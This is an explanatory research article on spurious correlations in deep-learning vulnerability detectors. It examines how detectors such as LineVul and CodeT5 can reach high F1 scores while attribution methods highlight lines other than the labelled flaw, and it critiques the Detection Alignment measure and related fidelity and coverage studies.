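# Spurious correlations in deep-learning vulnerability detection: why a high F1 score can coexist with the wrong lines

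## How vulnerability detectors are trained, scored and asked for lines

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash the program, read private data or take over the machine. Security teams have long searched for such flaws with static analysers, which compare source code with patterns that experts wrote. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to find them. A network learns from thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or safe, then classifies functions it has not seen.

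Some of these detectors score very well on the standard datasets, but when researchers trace which lines of code influenced a "vulnerable" prediction, they often find lines unrelated to the flaw. One suspected cause is spurious correlation, in which a feature, such as a call to a particular library routine, is associated with the vulnerable label in a dataset without being part of the vulnerability. A model that has learned such a feature can classify a function correctly while relying on irrelevant lines.

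### From a security patch to a label

Most of this research concerns function-level detection, which means deciding whether a function contains a security vulnerability from its code alone. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) treats this as binary classification. Each function in the training data is labelled 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. A label of 1 can stand for very different faults. The description of the released Devign data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, mentions resource leaks, use-after-free errors (the program goes on using memory it has already given back) and denial-of-service attacks. The label does not show which of these is present, or where. The detector is also given only the function's own code, so it cannot check whether the calling code has already tested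 the length of a buffer.

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand is impractical, so most labels come from security patches. Open-source projects record every change as a commit, which preserves the code before and after. Many entries in public registers of known flaws, such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lead to the commit that fixed the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Dataset builders collect these commits and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new version, and every function the commit did not change, as safe. The old and new versions of one function make a patched pair. This method assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions, but developers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same commit, so many of the labels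 are wrong.

The same patches supply the ground-truth lines, which are the lines a dataset marks as vulnerable. The simplest rule marks the lines that the patch deleted or changed. That rule marks nothing when a patch only adds code, such as a missing length check. *LineVD* (Hin and Chen, 2022) therefore also marks every existing line linked to an added line by a control or data dependency, meaning roughly that one of the two lines determines whether the other runs or supplies a value to it.

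Their example is an integer overflow in a timer function of the Linux kernel. The fix removed a conversion to a smaller number type on line 22. Under the simple rule, only line 22 is ground truth. The wider rule adds lines 3, 19 and 21 because they have dependencies with the corrected statement. So which lines count as correct depends on the rule chosen, and it is also disputed whether patched lines mark the flaw at all.

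Either way, few lines are vulnerable. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) reports that 44,603 of the 5,060,449 lines in the BigVul dataset are vulnerable, or 0.88%. Within vulnerable functions, the median share is 7%, with an interquartile range of 2.5% to 20%. These functions average 95 lines by Hin and Chen's count, so a developer told only that a function is vulnerable still has many lines to read.

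### Four datasets

Four collections of C and C++ code recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Year | Functions | Vulnerable | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (released part) | 2019 | 27,318 | 12,460 | 45.6% |
| BigVul | 2020 | 188,636 | 10,900 | 5.8% |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | 349,437 | 18,945 | 5.4% |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | 235,768 | 6,968 | 3.0% |

Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built BigVul from 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types in 348 GitHub projects. They kept the code changes together with the CVE records, so later researchers could extract ground-truth lines from the dataset. Fu and Tantithamthavorn chose BigVul partly because they knew of no other dataset with line-level labels. Experimenters usually train on 80% of the functions, tune on 10% and test on the remaining 10%. The test set holds 18,864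 functions, 1,055 of them vulnerable, according to *StagedVulBERT* (2024), which describes a later detector trained on the same data.

Labelling Devign took more manual work. Zhou and colleagues filtered commits by security-related keywords, and four professional security researchers then spent about 600 hours deciding which of them fixed a vulnerability. The safe functions are the pre-change versions of functions edited in commits that didn't fix a vulnerability, so both classes consist of code that a developer was about to edit. The original collection covered the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg, but the public part contains only QEMU and FFmpeg and has no line labels.

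*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the four, gathered 7,514 fixing commits from 797 projects and applied the usual procedure to them.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to try to fix the problems of earlier datasets. They merged the commits of BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets and removed duplicate functions. They labeled functions more strictly, counting one as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the official description of the flaw names either the function or a file in which the commit changed only that function. They also split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, so that a model never trains on code newer than the code it is tested on.

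### Three detectors

CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5 learn in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns regularities from a large amount of unlabelled code. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled functions from a dataset such as BigVul. All three are transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of a word) using all the other tokens in the input.

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, pre-trained a model with 125 million parameters on Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. They trained it to fill in hidden tokens and to spot tokens that had been swapped for plausible alternatives. None of the six languages is C or C++, so a CodeBERT detector is trained on the language of these datasets only during fine-tuning. For classification, the model places a special token in front of the input and uses that token's final representation as a summary of the whole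 function. A small classifier then uses the summary to predict whether the function is vulnerable.

LineVul is CodeBERT fine-tuned on BigVul, with a second step that ranks the lines of any function it has flagged. *CodeT5* (Wang, 2021) introduced a model with a different layout, an encoder for input and a decoder for output, and with pre-training tasks based on the names of variables and functions. The model was pre-trained on eight languages, including C, according to *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023). The small version has 60 million parameters.

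These models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use them. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on CodeBERT and CodeT5 and uses LineVul as a baseline. We can't infer from such models what a fine-tuned large language model can do, let alone an agent that searches a whole project.

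### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, an experimenter compares its verdicts with the labels of the test set and counts. True positives (TP) are vulnerable functions that the detector flags, false positives (FP) are safe functions that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are vulnerable functions that it misses. Three measures follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

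F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. LineVul's published precision on BigVul was 0.97 and its recall was 0.86, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The seven earlier methods in Fu and Tantithamthavorn's comparison had F1 scores between 0.19 and 0.35.

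Researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy because vulnerable functions are rare. On BigVul, a program that labeled every function safe would be 94% accurate, but its recall and F1 would be zero. F1 still depends on how common vulnerable functions are in the dataset. A program that flagged every function would get an F1 of 0.63 on the released Devign data, 0.11 on BigVul and 0.06 on PrimeVul, so an F1 of 0.6 is slightly below this baseline on Devign but far above it on the other two.

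### From token scores to line scores

A function-level detector outputs a single label. To find out which lines influenced that label, researchers apply an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) use three such methods in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*.

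Attention scores need the least extra computation, since every transformer already produces them. In each layer, the model updates each token's representation by mixing in information from the other tokens, and a set of weights determines how much comes from each. The weights used to update any one token add up to 1. A token's score is the total weight it had in the updates of all the others, summed across the parallel "heads" in which the layer does this mixing. Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe LineVul as summing over all 12 layers, while Pintore and colleagues describe it as using only the first. A more basic problem is that a large weight shows that information moved between tokens, but that information may have had little effect on the verdict. Pintore and colleagues add that code syntax and a token's position can distort the scores.

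Integrated gradients start from the model's output instead. The method needs a baseline, an input without content, such as a row of padding tokens. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the real function and measures at every step how strongly the output reacts to a slight change in each component of the input. In symbols, for component i,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

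where x is the real input, x′ the baseline, f the model's output and α the fraction of the way travelled. The reason for the detour is that a model already certain of its answer may hardly react to a small change at the end point, even though the token did a lot to produce that certainty. Because the method uses only the model's gradients, it also works on networks that are not transformers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output score and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons of the layer below, according to rules about how much each one contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until the score is spread over the input tokens. Pintore and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version with rules for the attention layers of transformers.

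All three methods give each token a score, and a line's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose the line `strcpy(buf, name);` splits into six tokens with scores of 0.30, 0.02, 0.10, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.02. The line then scores 0.60. Pintore and colleagues then rescale the line scores to run from 0 to 1, so that methods with different units can be compared. When token scores cannot be negative, as with attention, summing can let a long line outrank a short one merely because it has more tokens.

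Researchers can then compare the result with the ground-truth lines. Pintore and colleagues show a short BigVul function that a fine-tuned CodeBERT correctly classifies as vulnerable. The patch marks line 4, but lines 3 and 5 have the highest relevance.

### An invented example: F1 of 0.90 with the wrong lines

That CodeBERT verdict counts as correct in the F1 score. A hypothetical example shows how much such verdicts can raise the score. A test set contains 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector has learned only to flag any function that calls a certain routine. The routine is called in 45 of the vulnerable functions and 5 of the safe ones.

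The detector raises 50 alerts, of which 45 are correct, so its precision is 45/50 = 0.90. It finds 45 of the 50 vulnerable functions, so its recall and F1 are also 0.90. That F1 would rank it close to LineVul.

An attribution method that works properly will point to the line with the call, because nothing else influenced the detector's verdict. If the flaw is on that line in only 5 of the 45 functions that the detector correctly flagged, the method will find the right line in 11% of them. This is not much better than chance, since a line picked at random would be correct 7% of the time in a BigVul function with the median share of flawed lines.

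F1 is still 0.90, however many of the 45 functions have the flaw on the line with the call, because TP, FP and FN are counted by comparing verdicts with function labels, without checking lines. Accuracy (99% here) and the false-positive rate, the share of safe functions wrongly flagged (5 of 950, or about 0.5%), are also unaffected. A second detector that recognised the actual flaw in each of its 45 hits, but also missed 5 vulnerable functions and raised 5 false alarms, would get the same scores.

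## The Detection Alignment experiment on three transformer detectors

Researchers used to check whether a detector relies on the flawed lines by manually reading the code that an attribution method had highlighted, one function at a time. Pintore and colleagues wanted a score that a program could compute for a whole test set. Their score, Detection Alignment (DA), runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the lines that drove a prediction and the ground-truth lines.

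Detection Alignment (DA) was low for all the tested versions of CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5, including two models with F1 scores above 0.9. The paper concluded that most of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts were due to non-vulnerable lines. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because DA can be low even when the vulnerable line has the highest score.

### How the score is calculated

The calculation starts from the line scores of an attribution method, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For one function,

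DA = Σₗ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σₗ max(rₗ, gₗ)

where rₗ is the rescaled relevance of line l, and gₗ is 1 if l is a ground-truth line and 0 if it is not. The formula is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. Here one of the sets is "fuzzy", meaning that a line can belong to it partly, to the degree given by its relevance.

Since gₗ is always 0 or 1, the numerator is the total relevance of the ground-truth lines, and the denominator is the number of ground-truth lines plus the total relevance of all the other lines.

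Suppose an invented five-line function has relevance scores of 0.1, 0.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, and line 4 is the flawed one. The numerator of DA is line 4's score, 0.4. The denominator is 1 for line 4 plus the scores of the other lines (0.1 + 0.0 + 1.0 + 0.9), which makes 3.0. DA is therefore 0.4 / 3.0, or about 0.13. DA would reach 1 only if line 4 scored 1.0 and every other line scored 0.

Pintore and colleagues apply the formula only to vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and assign a DA of 0 to those it misses. They then average DA over the vulnerable functions in the test set, so a model's DA depends on how many of these functions it finds as well as on where the relevance lies.

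### Nine models and one test set

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three detectors separately on BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul, which gave nine models. They trained each model for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the best F1 on the validation functions. They tested all nine on BigVul's test set because DA requires ground-truth lines, which BigVul has. The six models trained on Devign or PrimeVul were therefore tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

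For each model, the researchers calculated Detection Alignment four times, using first-layer attention, last-layer attention, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. They included the first layer to compare the results with LineVul's own way of ranking lines, and the last because later layers often hold information more specific to the predicted class.

| Trained on | Model | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, last-layer attention | DA, relevance propagation | DA, integrated gradients |
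|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
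| PrimeVul | LineVul | below 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

Trained on BigVul, LineVul and CodeT5 have F1 scores above 0.9 but DA values of at most 0.122. CodeBERT has less than half their F1 and about the same DA.

The Devign models perform poorly on this test set, with F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13, close to the 0.11 that flagging every function would get. Pintore and colleagues attribute this partly to Devign's labels, since earlier work found that only 24% of the functions it marks as vulnerable really are. Yet the Devign models have similar DA to the BigVul models. The Devign version of CodeT5 even has a higher DA than the BigVul version under relevance propagation (0.131 against 0.078) and integrated gradients (0.138 against 0.078).

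On PrimeVul, LineVul failed completely, and the other two detectors had F1 scores of 0.17 and 0.29, with DA values close to zero. The low F1 scores are surprising because PrimeVul includes BigVul's commits, so the models may have been trained on some of the test functions, although sometimes with a different label.

First-layer attention gives a higher DA than last-layer attention in every row except CodeT5 on PrimeVul, where the two are nearly equal. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the first layers may capture more meaningful patterns. But first-layer attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, before the model has combined them into any judgement of the function. First-layer DA is also nearly the same whether the model was trained on BigVul, where it learned to classify well, or on Devign, where it did not. So it may have little to do with how the model classifies a function.

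Pintore and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and Detection Alignment (DA), which would mean that models with higher F1 tend to have lower DA. The result is not statistically significant, and they draw no strong conclusion from it. With only eight models, a rank correlation must go beyond roughly ±0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The sign also varies with the explanation method. Calculated separately for each method from the table's eight complete rows, the correlation is −0.31 for first-layer attention, −0.55 for relevance propagation, −0.45 for integrated gradients and +0.45 for last-layer attention.

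### The `strcpy` and `memcpy` example

Git's `path_name()` function, which Pintore and colleagues took from BigVul, shows how a DA value comes about. It joins a file name and the names of its parent directories into one path. It first adds up the lengths of the names and reserves a buffer of that size. On line 14, `strcpy` copies the file name to the end of the buffer. A loop starting on line 15 then puts the directory names in front of it, using `memcpy` on line 18.

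BigVul marks line 14 as the flaw. `strcpy` copies text of any length, so it writes past the end of the buffer if the name is too long. The CodeBERT model trained on Devign flagged the function correctly, but first-layer attention ranked lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19 as the most relevant.

Line 14 had a relevance of 0.3538. Dividing this by the denominator, 8.3921, gives a DA of 0.042.

The function has 23 lines, and line 14 contributes 1 to the denominator, so the other 22 lines had a total relevance of 7.3921, an average of 0.34. The `strcpy` line was therefore about as relevant as a typical line of the function. If it had received the maximum relevance of 1.0 and the others had stayed the same, DA would have been 1 / 8.3921 = 0.12. That is about the average for the BigVul models, so a DA of 0.12 is possible even when the ground-truth line ranks first.

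Pintore and colleagues suggest that the `memcpy` line has high relevance because the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability, which would be a spurious correlation. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 functions.

The counts make this plausible, but they cover only vulnerable functions. `memcpy` is common in C code generally, and if it were just as frequent in Devign's safe functions, a model could not use it to separate the classes. We'd need the count for the safe functions too to establish a correlation with the label. The rarity of `strcpy` is better evidence for a different point, that 36 examples gave the model little chance to learn that the call is risky.

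It is also doubtful that line 14 is the flaw and line 18 is irrelevant. King (2015), in *0023-CVE-2016-2315.patch*, replaced `strcpy` with `memcpy` under the title "prefer memcpy to strcpy", which explains why BigVul marks line 14. But Red Hat, a Linux company, recorded in its bug tracker that the vulnerability's official number refers instead to the use of the type `int` for the length of the name on line 5. The length of a very long name can exceed the largest value an `int` can hold and wrap around to a negative number, so the program reserves too little space. MITRE's registry entry, *CVE-2016-2315*, likewise describes an "incorrect integer data type" that leads to a buffer overflow.

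Line 14 is arguably vulnerable too. In annotated code on the security site Openwall (2016), the person who reported the problem identified `strcpy` as the out-of-bounds write. So line 5 contains the cause, but the damage can happen on line 14. The `memcpy` on line 18 writes into the same buffer and can also overflow it if the buffer is too small. This makes the model's attention to lines 15 to 19 look less like a mistake, although the model still gave no special weight to line 5.

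Pintore and colleagues also suggest using DA during training to push models towards the relevant code. For this function, that would push the model towards `strcpy` and away from the `int` on line 5.

The example is also weak evidence that a detector can have a high F1 while relying on the wrong lines. The model's F1 is 0.13, barely above what flagging every function would achieve, so its correct verdict on one vulnerable function may mean very little.

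Pintore and colleagues add a second example, a Linux kernel function that allocates memory for direct access by devices. The ground-truth line is line 4, where the memory may become executable and so let an attacker gain extra privileges. The relevance is concentrated on line 8, and DA is 0. However, the detector missed this function, and the rule for missed functions sets DA to 0 wherever the relevance lies. The reported numbers fit that rule. The denominator is 1, which is line 4's contribution alone, and it would have been higher if line 8's relevance had counted.

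### How low a DA of 0.12 is

Pintore and colleagues do not report a chance baseline, which is the DA that uninformative line scores would produce. Some invented cases show why the DA values are hard to interpret without one. Each case is a 20-line function with one flawed line.

| Relevance of the flawed line | Relevance of the other 19 lines | Rank of the flawed line | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 each | tied with all others | 0.048 |
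| 1.0 | 0.5 each | first | 0.095 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 each | first | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 for one line, 0.05 for the other 18 | second | 0.31 |

When all lines have the same relevance, the scores contain no information and DA is 0.048. Random scores that average 0.5 give nearly the same DA. Even when the flawed line clearly ranks first, DA can be as low as 0.095 because the moderate scores of the other 19 lines add up. A developer who read the lines in order of relevance would find the flaw at once. In the last row, the developer would read a harmless line first, yet DA is more than three times as high.

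DA measures both how relevant the ground-truth lines are and how little relevance there is everywhere else. Relevance outside the ground-truth lines lowers DA most in long functions, because small scores can add up over more lines.

The BigVul figures from Fu and Tantithamthavorn allow a rough estimate of the chance level on real data. If every line has a relevance of 0.5, DA is about 0.02 for a function in which 2.5% of the lines are vulnerable (the lower quartile), 0.07 at the median share of 7%, and 0.17 at the upper quartile of 20%. If every ground-truth line instead has a relevance of 1.0 and all other lines stay at 0.5, the ranking is perfect, but DA for the median function is still only 0.13.

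The averages for the BigVul and Devign models lie between 0.078 and 0.138. Uninformative line scores could produce such values, and so could a fairly good ranking with a lot of relevance spread over the rest of the function. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is correct.

*Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (Petković, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020) presents the measure that inspired DA. It compares ordered lists, and the degree to which an item belongs to a set depends on its rank. The index is scale-invariant, so stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. Pintore and colleagues kept the idea of partial membership but used the rescaled relevance instead of the rank, so two sets of scores with the same order can have very different DA values.

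Rescaling may cause another distortion, because integrated gradients and relevance propagation can give a line a negative score, meaning that it counted against the predicted label. If the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1, a line with no influence ends up above 0 whenever another line is negative, which would increase the denominator. This is probably not the main reason for the low values, though, because Pintore and colleagues got very similar results with absolute token scores, which are never negative.

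A chance baseline would be easy to produce by shuffling the line scores within each function and recomputing DA. Another option is a measure with a known chance level, such as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable line scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Uninformative scores get 50%, and *ANVIL* (2024) reports 49.6% for LineVul's line scores on projects outside its training data.

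### Missed functions and cut-off functions

Because missed functions count as 0, the reported average is a product:

average DA = recall × average DA of the functions that the detector found

The results table doesn't list recall, so we can't calculate the second factor exactly. But because precision cannot exceed 1, recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1). Dividing the reported DA by this minimum gives an upper bound on the average DA of the detected functions.

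| Trained on | Model | F1 | Lowest possible recall | Reported DA, first-layer attention | Highest possible DA of detected functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.122 | 0.141 |
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.124 | 0.50 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.0045 | 0.027 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

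LineVul and CodeT5 find most of the vulnerable functions in BigVul, so missed functions hardly affect their Detection Alignment (DA). Even after the largest possible correction for those misses, DA stays below 0.15.

CodeBERT's average DA on the functions it detected is less certain. If it raised few alerts and nearly all were correct, its recall would be near 0.25 and this average could be as high as 0.5. If it instead found most of the vulnerable functions but also raised many false alarms, the average would be close to the reported 0.124. The similar DA scores for CodeBERT and LineVul in the main table therefore don't show that the two models rely on the ground-truth lines to the same extent.

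Low recall probably explains some of the near-zero PrimeVul values, but not all of them. With an F1 of 0.17, CodeBERT must have found at least 98 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions. The DA values of all 1,055 functions add up to about 0.046, roughly the DA of `path_name()` alone, so the functions CodeBERT found had an average DA of at most 0.0005. This is far below what evenly spread relevance would give. It looks as if nearly every function the model found also had a DA of zero, and Pintore and colleagues do not explain why. The ground-truth lines of these functions may have been outside the part the model could read, or the fixes may have only added code, so that BigVul marked no lines. The F1 and DA calculations may also be inconsistent with each other.

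The limit on input length affects every row of the table. All three detectors take at most 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions (40%) are longer than that. The rest of the function never reaches the model, so ground-truth lines there cannot receive any relevance. The experimenters don't mention removing such lines from the ground truth. If they didn't, even an ideal detector would have had an average DA below 1.

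Some of these zeros are still informative about the detector, however. If all the ground-truth lines come after the cut and the model still flags the function, it must have used something in the first 510 tokens, which may be an earlier part of the same fault or a spurious correlation.

The best evidence in the experiment comes from comparing the BigVul and Devign models, since both were tested on the same functions and the same ground-truth lines. The Devign models are little better than a program that flags everything, so they can serve as a makeshift baseline. If CodeT5 had reached its F1 of 0.93 by learning to recognise the flawed lines, we would expect its BigVul version to place more relevance on them than its Devign version, which learned almost nothing useful for BigVul. It places less under both relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Recall cannot explain this, because even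 after the largest possible correction the BigVul version is at 0.09 with both methods, while the Devign version has at least 0.13 and 0.14. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions did not flag exactly the same functions and may differ in how widely they spread their relevance.

So the experiment gives good reason to think that a model can reach a very high F1 without any visible shift of relevance towards the ground-truth lines. It doesn't establish that most correct verdicts were due to spurious correlations. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026), an evaluation of a system that detects, locates and explains vulnerabilities, cites the work for the more modest point that function-level prediction does not automatically imply reliable localisation. The LineVul and CodeT5 results do support that point.

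### A second check on LineVul

Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025), in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, asked a similar question about LineVul with a simpler measure. They retrained it on BigVul and got an F1 of 0.92, close to the published 0.91. The retrained model correctly flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. For those 937 functions, they computed integrated gradients, added up the token scores on each line, and counted any line with a total above zero as having contributed to the verdict.

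By this standard, 62% of the ground-truth lines had contributed (Al Debeyan and colleagues give 62% in their results but 57% in their conclusion). This seems much better than the DA of 0.096 that Pintore and colleagues found for LineVul with integrated gradients on the same test set, but the two results are compatible because the measures differ. Al Debeyan and colleagues count how many ground-truth lines have a positive score, regardless of how large the score is or how many harmless lines also have one. If the flawed line and eleven others in a 20-line function have slightly positive scores, agreement is 100%, but DA would be low.

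This measure also lacks a chance baseline. If about half of all lines in a function have positive totals, then about half of the ground-truth lines will have them by chance. Whether 62% is good depends on what share of the other lines have positive totals, which Al Debeyan and colleagues do not report. But their claim that the remaining predictions rested on dataset biases is too strong, because the lack of a positive score on a ground-truth line doesn't show what the model used instead.

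The lines that contributed to the predictions did show direct signs of bias. In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one of those lines was a comment. Comments don't affect what a program does, so they cannot contain the vulnerability. However, a small positive score for one comment line may not have changed the verdict. LineVul also appeared to react to lines that managed memory or checked input but were not flawed. This resembles the suspected role of `memcpy` in the Devign model.

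Al Debeyan and colleagues then tried to remove these biases from the data. They deleted all comments, added patched versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples, and dropped vulnerable functions that differed from their patched versions only in the comments. The number of vulnerable functions fell from 10,900 to 7,716, which suggests that almost a third of BigVul's vulnerable functions had no code difference for a model to learn.

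On the cleaned data, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and the agreement from 62% to 68%. Over ten runs, the increase in F1 was statistically significant. Al Debeyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model should be more reliable in practice. But the cleaning changed the test data as well as the training data, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Agreement may also have risen because the cleaned data no longer contains changed comment lines, which the original ground truth could include. Even with an F1 of 0.96, about a third of the ground-truth lines had no positive score.

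Al Debeyan and colleagues also examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed and judged the main cause to be its length limit of 512 tokens (510 plus two special markers). They report that 69% of all vulnerable lines in BigVul come after this limit. That is hard to reconcile with an agreement of 62%, because a line that the model never reads can't have a positive score. The 62% must refer either to visible lines only or to functions much shorter than those in the dataset as a whole.

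Replacing CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model for longer inputs, and raising the input limit to 1,024 tokens increased recall from 0.88 to 0.93 and F1 from 0.92 to 0.94. On the cleaned data, F1 stayed at 0.96 with the longer input, perhaps because deleting the comments had already brought more of each function within the original limit.

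## Whether the detector, the explanation or the labelled lines are at fault

The highlighted lines of a correctly flagged function may differ from the ground-truth lines for three reasons. The detector may rely on irrelevant code, the attribution method may give high scores to lines that hardly affected the prediction, or the ground-truth lines may not be where the flaw is. Low Detection Alignment could result from any of these. Pintore and colleagues note that separate tests of attribution methods could help distinguish a misaligned detector from a poor explanation.

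To find out which is at fault, researchers can change one component and leave the other two as they are.

| Suspected fault | What to change | What to keep | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Its training data | Attribution method, ground-truth lines | The highlighted lines move towards the flaw |
| Attribution method | The attribution method | Detector, ground-truth lines | Different methods highlight different lines for the same verdict |
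| Ground-truth lines | The rule for marking lines | Detector, attribution method | Agreement depends on which defensible rule is used |

The faults can also occur together. In Git's `path_name()`, the marked line was disputable, and the model also gave no special weight to the line with the wrong integer type.

### Fidelity and line coverage

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten attribution methods on seven detectors. Four (Devign, Reveal, IVDetect and DeepWuKong) turn code into a graph that shows, for instance, which statements supply values to which others. The other three (TokenLSTM, VulDeePecker and SySeVR) read code as a sequence of tokens. All seven are older designs than the transformers in the Detection Alignment experiment.

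The test functions came from BigVul and the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a collection of test programs with known flaws. Most of the detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 on SARD but much lower scores on BigVul. Cheng and colleagues applied the attribution methods only to vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged.

Their first measure, fidelity, is how far the prediction changes when the highlighted code is removed. For the token-based detectors,

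fidelity = (1/T) × Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)]

where T is the number of functions, f(xᵢ) is the predicted probability that function i is vulnerable, and xᵢ* is the same function after the experimenters have altered its k highest-scoring tokens. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30, fidelity for that function is 0.65.

The second measure compares the highlighted code with the labelled lines:

line coverage = highlighted tokens in the labelled lines / all tokens in the labelled lines

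Cheng and colleagues calculated coverage separately for triggering lines, where the fault takes effect, and fixing lines, which the repair changes. In one SARD program, lines 3 to 5 create and fill a 50-byte buffer called `data`, and line 6 declares a 100-byte buffer called `dest`. Line 9 is the triggering line because it copies 99 bytes from `data` to `dest`, reading past the end of `data`. Lines 3 to 5 are the fixing lines because the official repair enlarges `data` to 100 bytes.

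The table shows the results for TokenLSTM on SARD with seven highlighted tokens per function. SHAP and LIME vary the input and fit a simple model to the detector's responses. Gradient × input multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it. DeepLift compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input.

| Attribution method | Fidelity | Coverage of fixing lines |
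|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Highest possible | – | 0.85 |

SHAP and DeepLift have the lowest fidelity but the highest coverage. All five methods beat random tokens on both measures, but their coverage is far below the maximum possible, which is less than 1 because the fixing lines often have more than seven tokens. On BigVul, coverage for the same detector was between 0.04 and 0.09, compared with 0.05 for random tokens and a maximum possible 0.30.

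The results were similar for the graph-based detectors. DeepLift had the highest fidelity on DeepWuKong and Reveal but covered fewer triggering lines than a random choice would have.

Reveal correctly flagged a function in tcpdump, a network monitoring tool, and another in curl, a program for transferring data. The flaw in the curl function is a single subtraction, `len -= cut`, which should be `len -= cut + 1`. None of five attribution methods highlighted the flawed line in either function, and the five also disagreed with one another. They can't all have been right about which code most influenced Reveal's predictions, so at least some of the disagreement is the fault of the attribution methods.

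### Why high fidelity need not bring high coverage

Fidelity depends on whether the highlighted code affects the detector's output, and coverage on whether it matches the labelled lines. If a detector flags every call to a certain routine, highlighting the call gives high fidelity but low coverage wherever the flaw is on another line. The weak correlation between fidelity and coverage is therefore what we'd expect if the detectors rely on irrelevant code.

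It could also come from flaws in fidelity itself. Masking tokens leaves gaps in the code, and a detector that has never trained on such code may change its prediction because the input is unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model's training covered that kind of change. By this standard, masking methods fail the second condition. Gradient methods fail the first, since the response to a tiny change may not predict the response to removing a whole token.

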